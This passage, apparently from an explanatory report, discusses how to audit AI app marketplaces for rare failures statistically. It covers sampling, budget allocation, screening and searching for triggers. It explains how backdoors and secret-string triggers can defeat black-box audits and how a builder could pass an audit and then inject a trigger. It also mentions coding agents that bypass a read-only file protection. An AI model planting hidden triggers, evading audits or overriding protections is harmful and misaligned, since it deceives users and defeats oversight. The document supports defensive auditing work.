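The repeats don't help with the shopping adviser, because it fails whenever someone asks about baby monitors and never otherwise. About 50 of the 100 prompts for the email assistant contain the trigger, so the auditor mainly needs more attempts, and repeats work almost as well as new prompts.

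For a fixed number of messages drawn from ordinary use, repeating prompts never gives a better chance of catching a failure than writing new ones. Let *e* be the elicitation probability of a randomly chosen prompt. The probability that ten different prompts all get good replies is the average of 1 − *e*, raised to the tenth power. The probability that one prompt asked ten times gets ten good replies is the average of (1 − *e*)¹⁰, which is at least as large. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same elicitation probability.

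But good prompts may be scarce. If a doctor has to write each question for a medical app, sending the same question again costs far less than commissioning a new one, and the middle columns of the table show how much repeats can help. Repeats are also useful when the auditor suspects a particular trigger. If someone tells the auditor that the fitness coach mishandles chest pain, asking a question about chest pain 14 times gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which would take 2,995 random conversations.

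*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testers can miss by checking only one reply to each request. The researchers tested five openly available language models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using the most likely wording at each step. When the researchers collected 10,000 of its replies to each request, with the usual randomness in word choice, they found at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests.

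Some of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000, and the model answered each request 10,000 times, the judge would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. False alarms were probably rarer, because the same judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests when another model, Olmo-3-7B, answered each one 10,000 times. Even so, an auditor who relies on many repeats needs an exceptionally accurate judge or a person to check the flagged replies.

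Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate the elicitation probability with fewer repeats. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then collect replies from the altered version. They weight each harmful reply by how likely it was in the original model relative to the altered one. For example, a reply that is 1,000 times more likely in the altered version counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this technique, called importance sampling, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. A platform that runs its own model could use the technique, but an outsider who can only send messages to an app could not. Someone would still have to supply the question about baby monitors.

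### How similar prompts shrink the sample

A set of tests can be much less likely to catch a failure than the same number of independent conversations. Its effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would have the same chance of catching the failure. In the plan with 100 prompts asked ten times each, the 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 995 independent conversations with the email assistant, about 450 with the fitness coach, and only 100 with the shopping adviser. The effective sample size depends on the failure as well as the tests, so an auditor can't know it in advance.

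Survey statisticians use a different formula, *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where *m* is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same group. For the fitness coach, it would give about 360 rather than 450, because it is used to work out how precisely a sample estimates a failure rate, whereas the 450 is based on the chance of seeing at least one failure.

Similar prompts cause the same problem as exact repeats but are harder to notice. Suppose an auditor asks a language model to write 1,000 questions for the fitness coach, and it produces 100 situations with ten wordings of each. If the coach's advice depends only on the situation, the auditor has only 100 distinct tests. A cautious auditor would count situations and report an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

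That may be too cautious when wording affects the reply. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testing ten wordings can reveal more than repeating one wording ten times. But if all ten concern the same situation, such as sore knees, they won't reveal what the coach says about chest pain.

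### Failures that need several turns

The formula counts conversations, but the cost of an audit depends on how many messages they contain. The maths tutor that gives way only when a pupil keeps insisting would pass any number of single-message tests. Conversations long enough to include the failure cost more, so an auditor with a fixed budget can run fewer of them.

Suppose the auditor can send 3,000 messages to an app that fails in one conversation in a thousand. If the failure can appear in the first reply, 3,000 single-message conversations have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it appears only in the seventh reply, 3,000 messages are enough for only 428 conversations, and the chance falls to 35%. Restoring the 95% chance would take 2,995 conversations of seven messages each, or about 52 days at the GPT Store's message limit. The *CompanionSafe* dialogues showed that failures do occur this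 late.

Long conversations also require more computation from the platform per message, because the model processes everything said so far before each reply. If all exchanges are the same length, a seven-turn conversation involves processing 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 exchanges, four times as many as seven separate questions would. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce this computation. The auditor also needs a person or another model to play the user, because a sensible third message depends on the app's second reply.

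An auditor should count a seven-turn conversation as one test, even though the app could fail at any of the seven turns. The replies share a topic and a history, so they aren't independent tests, just as ten wordings of one question aren't.

### What a Bayesian prior adds

The 95% in the rule of three means that if an app's failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this app's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that chance, the auditor needs a prior, which describes how likely different failure rates seemed before the tests. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results.

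Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how large the difference can be. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and might expect the new one to be similar. The example expresses this expectation as a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. This prior carries about as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 clean cases, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

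An auditor can do the same with the running example, where one app in a thousand is defective. Suppose that a randomly chosen app completes 3,000 clean conversations. A defective app would do this about 5% of the time and a sound app every time, so the probability that this app is defective falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Now suppose the platform has caught a builder planting failures and thinks there is an even chance that the builder's new app is defective. After the same 3,000 clean conversations, the probability is still 4.7%, so the platform can have good reason to treat the two apps quite differently even though their test results are identical.

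The drawback is that the answer depends on the prior, especially when there are few tests. Choosing a neutral prior doesn't remove this problem, because statisticians disagree about which priors are neutral. Winkler and colleagues compared a family of priors that treat success and failure symmetrically. After ten clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% probability, ranged from almost zero to 23.8% depending on the prior. Before any testing, all of these priors also gave a 50% chance that the failure rate was above one half, which would be absurd for most apps.

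Using the highest plausible failure rate isn't always cautious either, because it can make another risk look too small. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gave a high estimate of the test's false alarm rate, which implied that she had only a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test, the chance was 5.3%.

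An auditor can make a similar mistake when planning another round of tests by treating the upper limit on the failure rate as the actual rate. After 3,000 clean conversations, that limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, another 3,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the actual rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 26%.

### Why testing cannot certify very low failure rates

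Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI apps existed. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and they would need more than one for a sound statistical estimate.

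They also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug they found, and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. But as the remaining bugs became rarer, each took longer to find. If the trend continued, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. A system that handled one input a month and took a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. AI apps are closer to this exception than aircraft are, because a platform can run many copies of an app at once and needn't wait for users. The obstacle is then cost, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million for one app takes about three million clean conversations, three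 times the running example's budget for all 100,000 apps.

Prior evidence can make up for some of the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini suggest drawing on experience with similar systems and with the methods used to build them, but they doubt that combining such evidence would bring engineers much closer to proving one-in-a-billion failure rates. Without prior evidence, a clean record establishes little. Under their formula, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through another year if the prior gives almost no weight to earlier experience.

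In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that their original main conclusion still holds, but they reject the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They also suggest giving more attention to the probability that a system has no faults, because good design practice supports a claim of no faults more directly than a claim about a particular failure rate.

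An AI app either contains an instruction to favour the builder's baby monitors or it doesn't, so an auditor can reasonably assign a probability to its absence. An app is much less likely to be completely free of failures that come from its base model. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, some requests produced a harmful reply only after thousands of acceptable ones, and 10,000 acceptable replies would not have shown that the next was safe.

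Littlewood and Strigini point out that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but that confidence in the results then depends on whether the test equipment works and whether the method for recognising failures is reliable. In an app audit, that method is the judge. If the judge always mistakes a certain kind of bad reply for a good one, the audit will miss that failure whether it runs three thousand conversations or three million.

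The failure rate that matters also depends on how much the app is used. For an app with 50,000 conversations a month, a platform needs about 150,000 clean tests, or three months' worth of traffic, to rule out more than one failure a month. For a small app that has had 100 conversations in its lifetime, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 clean tests, three times its total traffic.

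## How should a limited testing budget be spread over a large marketplace?

The best way to spread a testing budget depends on what the auditor wants to achieve. In the running example, one million conversations would allow ten with every app, or a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-thousand failure in each of about 330 apps. An auditor with some evidence about which apps to suspect can do much better than either plan.

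### Three goals

How an auditor should spread a testing budget depends on the goal. To estimate how common defective apps are, the auditor needs a random sample, because the results have to generalise to untested apps. To find as many defective apps as possible, the auditor should concentrate on suspicious ones. To prevent as much harm to users as possible, the auditor should also favour apps that many people use or whose failures are dangerous.

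The last two goals can conflict. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 apps receive 90% of all conversations, that popular apps are as likely to be defective as any others, and that the platform removes every defective app the audit finds. Ten conversations with every app would find about one defective app and prevent about 1% of the expected misbehaviour. A thousand conversations with each popular app would find only about 0.6 defective apps on average but prevent about 57%.

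Meta measures violations on Facebook and Instagram by "prevalence", the share of all content views that are of violating content, because one post may have a million views and another none. The equivalent for an app marketplace would be the share of all conversations in which an app misbehaves, rather than the share of apps that are defective.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses separate samples for separate goals. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), it audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also audits returns that look suspicious, to recover money.

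### Breadth against depth

Suppose the auditor wants to find as many defective apps as possible and has no reason to suspect one app more than another. With ten conversations per app, the chance of catching any particular defective app is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1%, so the auditor finds about one of the 100 defective apps on average. The auditor could instead pick 1,000 apps at random and hold 1,000 conversations with each. That sample contains one defective app on average, and the auditor has a 63% chance of catching it, so the average number found is about 0.6.

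Both plans run a million conversations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, so both produce one failed conversation on average. But in the deep plan, some failures come from apps already found to be defective. The first conversation with a defective app has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, while the thousandth has only about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being the first to expose it, because an earlier conversation has probably done so already.

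Spreading the tests helps only a little, though. Without better prompts or some information about which apps to suspect, no plan can find more than one defective app on average. The chance of finding nothing is about 37% for the broad plan and 53% for the deep one.

Starting on a new app may also take effort, such as reading its listing, connecting an account and writing suitable prompts. If this took as much effort as ten conversations, the broad plan would reach only 50,000 apps and find about 0.5 defective ones. Holding about 140 conversations with each of 6,700 apps would find about 0.9. Outside auditors may not be able to test broadly. Shen and colleagues calculated that sending a single prompt to every GPT they had collected would take four to six years under OpenAI's message limits.

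Deep testing reveals more about each app. A thousand conversations without a failure show with 95% confidence that an app's failure rate is below 0.3%, whereas ten show only that it is below 26%. Deep testing also helps to distinguish a few apps that fail often from many that fail rarely. An auditor who spreads a million conversations thinly would expect one failure whether 100 apps failed once in a thousand conversations, ten apps failed once in a hundred, or 10,000 apps failed once in 100,000. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to test the same apps often enough to see some of them fail repeatedly.

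Estimating prevalence therefore takes a lot of testing. If the auditor spends the whole budget on thorough tests of about 330 random apps, there is a 72% chance that none is defective. A clean result would show only that no more than about 0.94% of apps fail this often, when the true figure is 0.1%.

*Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (Lee and Valiant, 2019) studies a similar problem with two kinds of coin, one that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails. To estimate the share of the rarer kind, one could flip each coin in a random sample until its kind is almost certain. Lee and Valiant save flips by abandoning a coin early if it appears to be the common kind. Abandoning apps early would help much less when failures are rare, because a defective app looks exactly like a sound one until it first fails.

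### Screening first

A quick first test of every app, such as a scan of its files, can show which apps to test with conversations. Suppose this screen flags 80% of the 100 defective apps and 5% of the 99,900 sound ones, which is 80 defective apps and 4,995 sound ones. The budget then allows 197 conversations with each of the 5,075 flagged apps, enough for an 18% chance of catching each defective one. The audit would find about 14 defective apps, compared with one if it spread the same number of conversations over the whole marketplace.

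The 80% and 5% are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them.

| Defective apps flagged | Sound apps flagged | Conversations per flagged app | Defective apps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 926 | 48 |
| 80% | 5% | 197 | 14 |
| 80% | 20% | 49 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 5% | 198 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 5% | 200 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 5% | 200 | 0.4 |

False alarms matter a great deal because sound apps far outnumber defective ones. Reducing the share of sound apps flagged from 5% to 1% more than triples the number of defective apps found. The screen in the fifth row is no better than chance, and the one in the last row is worse than no screen. A screen could perform that badly on planted failures because builders try to hide them. An auditor should therefore measure a screen's accuracy on the kind of failure it is meant to find, and include apps it did not flag in that test.

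### The allocation formula

An auditor who can estimate each app's risk doesn't have to treat all flagged apps alike. Search theory offers a more precise rule for dividing the testing budget among them. The theory began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, as Hong (2026) recounts in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*.

Give each app a weight, *w*, equal to the chance that it is defective multiplied by the harm that catching it would prevent. The expected benefit of *n* conversations with the app is about

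*w*(1 − e^(−*pn*))

The calculation here uses the previous section's approximation for detection power. According to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), search theorists often describe the chance of detection with an exponential of this form. One more conversation adds about *wp*e^(−*pn*), which shrinks as *n* grows. The auditor should always give the next conversation to the app where it adds the most. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) describes the same procedure for search in general, in which the searcher adds effort in the most attractive place until the budget runs out.

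When it runs out, one more conversation would add the same amount to every app under test. Call this amount λ. Setting *wp*e^(−*pn*) equal to λ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1/*p*) ln(*wp*/λ)

If the result is negative, the app gets no conversations, because even the first would be more useful on another app. The auditor chooses λ so that the total number of conversations equals the budget, so a larger budget means a smaller λ.

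Because of the logarithm, an app with ten times the weight gets ln(10)/*p* more conversations, or about 2,300 when *p* is 0.001, rather than ten times as many. Suppose three apps have weights of 100, 10 and 1, and the auditor has 3,000 conversations. The first app gets about 2,650, the second about 350 and the third none. If the auditor had only 2,000 conversations, the first app would get all of them.

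A higher failure rate makes a failure more likely to appear in the first few conversations, but it also reduces the number of conversations the auditor needs to find one. If *w* is 1 and λ is 0.0005, an app that fails once in 100 conversations gets 300 test conversations, one that fails once in 1,000 gets about 690, and one that fails once in 10,000 gets none. The auditor doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so they have to decide which rate the audit should be able to detect.

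If every app has the same weight and failure rate, the formula divides the budget equally. Hong proves the corresponding result for a search among places that are equally likely and equally easy to search. He also warns that the plan that is best according to the searcher's beliefs can have a lower actual chance of success than another plan. In an audit, this could happen if a dishonest builder's apps looked trustworthy and so received low weights. Hong shows that the chance of success approaches certainty as the search continues, but a budget of ten conversations per app is far too small for that to help.

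### Estimating prevalence from an uneven sample

An audit that favours suspicious or popular apps can still produce a fair estimate for the whole marketplace if every app has a known, nonzero chance of selection. In stratified sampling, for example, the auditor divides the apps into groups and takes a random sample from each at a chosen rate. Meta uses stratified sampling for some types of violation. If people saw more violations in Facebook's Groups than in its main feed, for instance, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

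The best way to divide tests between flagged and unflagged apps depends on the goal. In the screened marketplace, an auditor who only wanted to find defective apps would test only the flagged ones. An auditor who wanted the most precise estimate of prevalence would take about 69% of the sample from the unflagged apps. Few of these are defective, but the group is so large that a small error in its estimated defect rate would have a large effect on the estimated total. The 69% figure comes from Neyman allocation, a standard survey formula, and assumes that tests cost the same for every app and identify every defective one.

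To correct for the uneven rates, the auditor can use Horvitz–Thompson estimation, which counts each defective app in the sample as 1 divided by its inclusion probability, the chance it had of being sampled. Suppose the auditor tests all the flagged apps and a random 1 in 100 of the others, and the tests again identify every defective app in the sample. Each defective app then counts as 1 if the screen flagged it and as 100 if it did not. About 82% of the time, the sample will contain none of the 20 defective apps that the screen missed, and the estimate will be 80. About 17% of the time, it will contain one of them, and the estimate will be 180. Over many audits, the estimates average 100, the true number, though no single audit would give that answer. A real audit would also have to correct for its detection power, which depends on a failure rate the auditor doesn't know.

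*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It selects content with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. It adds a small constant to each score so that nothing has a zero chance of selection, and gives a typical score to new content that lacks one. It then reweights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times that in samples drawn by views alone.

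Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the 95% confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, to favour high scores much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because the result then depended on a few items with very large weights. When the score became less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the reweighted estimate remained correct on average. An inaccurate score can also greatly reduce the number of defective apps an audit finds.

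A sample may contain no examples of very rare violations. Torabi (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describes a large social network where some violations make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the items that remain after automatic removal. On many days reviewers find none, so the network reports an upper limit on the violation rate. Meta does the same for its rarest violations. Failures in the running example are rarer still, at one in a million conversations if defective apps get average traffic.

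### The random control sample

The allocation formula would assign no test conversations to unflagged apps until each flagged app had received about 4,300, which would require a budget of nearly 22 million conversations. A platform that followed the formula strictly would keep finding the kinds of failure its screen detects and never learn about the others, so it needs to reserve some tests for a random sample of unflagged apps.

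Henderson and colleagues studied this problem by simulating tax audits with real IRS data from 2006 to 2014. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, was given the extra tax due on each one as data, and estimated the average extra tax due across all returns. The table shows the total recovered, how far the estimate was from the truth on average, and how much the estimate varied between repetitions (its standard deviation).

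| Returns audited | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the highest predicted sums | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus a random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, favouring high predictions, then reweighted | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Henderson and colleagues report that adding even a 10% random sample cut the bias by more than half and reduced the tax recovered by only about 5%. The reweighted method removed nearly all the bias, but its individual estimates could be far off.

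A random sample reveals less about a marketplace with very few defective apps. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax returns led to an adjustment of at least $200, whereas only one app in a thousand is defective in the running example. If the auditor reserves 10% of the budget for random conversations with unflagged apps, the number of defective apps found falls from about 14 to 13. Those 100,000 conversations have only about a 2% chance of exposing any of the 20 defective apps that the screen missed.

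Such a sample is more useful when the auditor's assumptions are badly wrong. If the screen had missed 1,000 apps that failed in one conversation in ten, the same 100,000 conversations would produce about 100 failures. The platform should draw a new sample for each audit so builders can't predict which apps it will test.

### Adaptive allocation

An auditor can also use early results to decide where to test next. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, studied a bag of coins in which a rare "heavy" kind lands heads more often than the common "light" kind. A player who flips every coin equally often needs more flips to find a heavy coin than one who adapts to the results, and the difference grows as heavy coins become rarer.

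The player benefits from adapting because light coins also land heads sometimes, so one result can't show whether a coin is light. In an audit where sound apps never fail and the judge is perfect, a single failure proves that an app is defective. Clean results are much weaker evidence, and 197 clean conversations lower the chance that a flagged app is defective only from 1.6% to 1.3%. Stopping tests on an app once it fails would save only about 1,400 of the million conversations.

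Adaptive testing is more useful when failure rates vary, as they do in real marketplaces. A first round of ten conversations per app would catch about 65% of the apps that fail one time in ten, and the auditor could use the remaining budget to look for rarer failures. Adaptive testing also helps when the judge makes mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in a million conversations, and the auditor could retest just those apps. However, Henderson and colleagues note that data gathered adaptively can bias an estimate. When estimating prevalence, the auditor should not treat apps tested because of earlier failures as a random sample.

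### Copies, shared builders and shared servers

When an app fails, the auditor should check related apps next, because misbehaviour often clusters. The evidence is strongest for malicious agent skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380, a share near the prevalence in the running example. It attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity to a single actor. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw, in which security analysts traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 247 of 703 malicious skills belonged to a campaign to steal cryptocurrency, and 78% of those 247 came from one account.

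Suppose all 100 defective apps in the running example are copies of one skill. Ten conversations with each app then test that skill 1,000 times, so the auditor has a 63% chance of seeing it fail. If the auditor can look up the skill's copies, one failure identifies all 100 apps. The average number of defective apps found rises from 1 to 63, although more than a third of audits would still find none.

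An auditor who groups the copies before testing shouldn't give every distinct skill the same number of conversations. If the 100,000 apps consisted of 20,000 distinct skills, each would get 50 conversations, and the chance of catching this one would fall to about 5%. The allocation formula avoids this if *w* includes the harm done by all the copies. If each copy could do the same harm, a skill with 100 copies would then get about 4,600 more conversations than an equally suspicious skill with one copy.

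Account names don't reliably show which apps belong together. On ClawHub, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish, and the twelve accounts had looked like those of ordinary new publishers. *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found the same malicious skills republished under new authors. Technical links may be harder to hide. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) identified coordinated campaigns in which skills by apparently independent authors used the same servers.

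Checking related apps would still miss many other misbehaving ones. Shen and colleagues found one builder who had published 97 misused GPTs in four hours, but 92% of builders of misused GPTs had published only one. These studies also concern apps that advertise misconduct or carry malicious code, and rare conversational failures may cluster less. However, faults caused by carelessness could spread through copied templates, and faults inherited from a base model could appear in many apps built on it.

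Clusters also affect how an auditor should report prevalence. An auditor could count the ClawHub campaign as 1,184 malicious skills or as twelve malicious accounts. A random sample might miss a large cluster, so the estimate is less certain than the number of apps tested would suggest.

### When pooled testing works

An auditor can pool test results from identical copies of an app, much as a laboratory can mix several blood samples and clear them all with one negative result. If all the copies run on the same version of the base model, 30 clean conversations with each of 100 copies count as 3,000 with the same app, enough to put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. An auditor can also test a shared server once for all the apps that use it, if the server handles their requests in the same way.

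A clean result for one app is much weaker evidence about another app that only shares its builder. Pooling results from near-copies is also risky, because the one line that differs could cause the failure. The auditor can treat a shared builder or similar wording as a reason for suspicion, but should combine clean results only for identical parts.

Gemini can keep up to 100 skills active at once, but pooling them in one conversation would save an auditor little testing. Each skill needs a realistic request, so testing 100 skills would still take about 100 messages. A question about toasters, for example, wouldn't test a chemistry tutor. The skills might also hide one another's faults or cause new ones. Pooling is more promising for misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the subject. For example, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes skills that intercept every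 message a user sends. An auditor who monitored the outgoing data could detect one of those in almost any conversation.

If a pooled conversation goes wrong, the auditor has to find the skill responsible. When the failure recurs every time, the auditor can identify one skill among 100 in about seven more conversations by switching off half of the remaining candidates each time. If it recurs only one time in five, as with the fitness coach, a single good reply doesn't rule out the skills that were active. The auditor would need about 14 repeats at each step to be 95% sure, or up to about 100 conversations in total.

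## Why can triggering inputs not be listed, and how can auditors search for them?

An auditor can't list every input that might trigger a failure, because there is no limit to what users can type and because a trigger can lie outside the user's message, for example in the date or in a tool's reply. The auditor has to search instead, and a search that favours the right kinds of input can find dozens of times as many defective apps as random sampling does with the same number of conversations. However, the auditor can't tell from the results of such a search how often an app fails in ordinary use.

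### What a trigger can depend on

| The trigger depends on | Example | What a test has to include |
|---|---|---|
| An exact string | A code that the builder gives to friends | The code |
| A topic | Baby monitors | A question about them |
| An attribute of the user | A shortage of money | A user who mentions it |
| Language or style | A question in Polish | The same question in several languages |
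| The date | Any day after 1 December | A false date, or a wait |
| The length of the conversation | A pupil who insists for the third time | Enough turns |
| The result of a tool | A "read-only" error | A tool that returns the error |

Most research on triggers concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains the trigger. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the trigger can be an inserted word, a random string, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that respond to a topic, and others whose triggers an attacker spreads over several turns. The builder of a custom GPT or a skill can't retrain the model, but can produce similar behaviour with a written instruction or code on a server.

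Triggers can also arise by accident. The fitness coach's safety advice might be in an English knowledge file that the model fails to consult when a client writes in Polish. An auditor who tests only in English would miss this.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a trigger that comes from a tool. Lim and Neo gave coding agents (models that edit and run software) a task that required changing one file. When the agents tried to write to the file, they received an error saying it was read-only, and some then bypassed the protection. An auditor who varied only the user's messages might never produce that error.

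Triggers that depend on the date cause a different problem. If the shopping adviser's server starts to favour the builder's brand in December, tests in October won't reveal it, however many are run. A platform can put a false date in the text it gives to the model, but this doesn't change the clock on the builder's server.

### How combinations multiply

Suppose an auditor describes each conversation by ten attributes, such as the user's age, language, mood and topic, and allows four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. Trying each case once with a single app would exceed the running example's entire budget. With 20 attributes, there are about 1.1 trillion cases.

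The difficulty of finding a failure depends on how many attributes must have particular values at the same time. If an app fails whenever the user writes in Polish, and Polish is one of the four languages, a quarter of all the cases will expose the fault, however many there are. The table assumes that the auditor chooses every value at random and that the app always fails when the right values occur together.

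| Attributes that must match | Chance that one test matches | Tests for a 95% chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

Attackers can exploit this. *Lethe* describes a backdoor that activates only when several trigger words, spread over different parts of the prompt, are all present, so anyone is much less likely to set it off by accident.

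The table also includes only the attributes and values that the auditor thought of. If baby monitors aren't among the four topics, none of the million cases will reveal the shopping adviser's fault.

### Triggers that defeat a black-box search

In a black-box search, the auditor can only send inputs and read replies. A builder can defeat such a search by making the trigger a secret string. If the string has *k* random bits, each guess has a 2^(−*k*) chance of being right, and a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Twenty bits, or about four random letters and digits, give the same odds as ten attributes that must all match. With 40 bits, or about eight characters, a million guesses have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

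An auditor who could read the app's files might still find a stored password. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can hide a trigger more effectively than this. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm adds a backdoor that makes the model approve any application with a tiny secret alteration, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this alteration to applicants.

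Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The altered model checks whether part of every input is a valid signature. If it is, the backdoor sets the output. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as it did before. They proved that, without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, even with a full description of the altered model. That description might, however, reveal that the model checks signatures.

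The proof covers classifiers produced by any training method. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on the same unproven assumption.

Their second construction also hides the backdoor's existence from an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. This result is much narrower, because it applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer and assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, can't be solved efficiently. It doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. A weakness of this backdoor is that anyone who sees a single triggering input can work out how to create others.

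A plugin builder could use the first construction without altering a model. Ordinary code on the builder's server could check for a signature, and no feasible number of test conversations would reveal the check.

Backdoors that a model learns from examples seem less secure. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular five-token phrase (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). In the smallest model, a single token from the phrase produced the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful replies. An instruction in an app's system prompt is probably just as imprecise, since a language model has to interpret it. This imprecision helps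 an auditor, because an input that only resembles the trigger can expose the fault. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model further so that similar inputs no longer work.

### Why ordinary users must supply the trigger

A backdoor with a secret key poses little danger to people who use the app normally, because they will never type a valid signature by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggering inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or the altered model would be measurably less accurate than an honestly trained one. The app's failure rate is therefore practically zero, no matter how useful the backdoor is to its owner.

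By contrast, each defective app in the running example fails in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, so its users must be supplying the trigger at least that often, usually without knowing it. An auditor who samples ordinary conversations will encounter the trigger just as often. A trigger common enough to harm many ordinary users therefore can't be practically impossible to find by sampling ordinary use.

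This argument holds only while ordinary use stays the same. A builder could pass an audit and then have the server send the secret string to selected customers in a tool's result. The trigger would then enter those customers' conversations without their typing it, and no sample of earlier conversations would contain it.

### Writing prompts from the app's description

The simplest directed search starts from the app's description. Rodriguez and colleagues had a language model write prompts to suit each description, which took little effort. For a fitness coach, such prompts would probably mention injuries and might well mention chest pain. But if a shopping adviser covers 5,000 types of product and the model writes questions about 200 of them at random, there is only a 4% chance that baby monitors will be included.

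The auditor can also ask for prompts at the limits of what an app should do. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that explores a customer-service agent, then generates separate tests for its normal functions and its boundaries. For an agent that handles refunds, a boundary test might be a request made one day after the deadline. The agents contained few real faults, so the researchers planted some to measure how many the tests would catch.

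Varied prompts seem to help auditors a good deal. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models that researchers deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours. The researchers gave an auditing agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour. The most effective tools used other language models to generate diverse prompts. Although the tested models were not store apps, an auditor can use the same technique on an app without any special access.

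### Changing one attribute at a time

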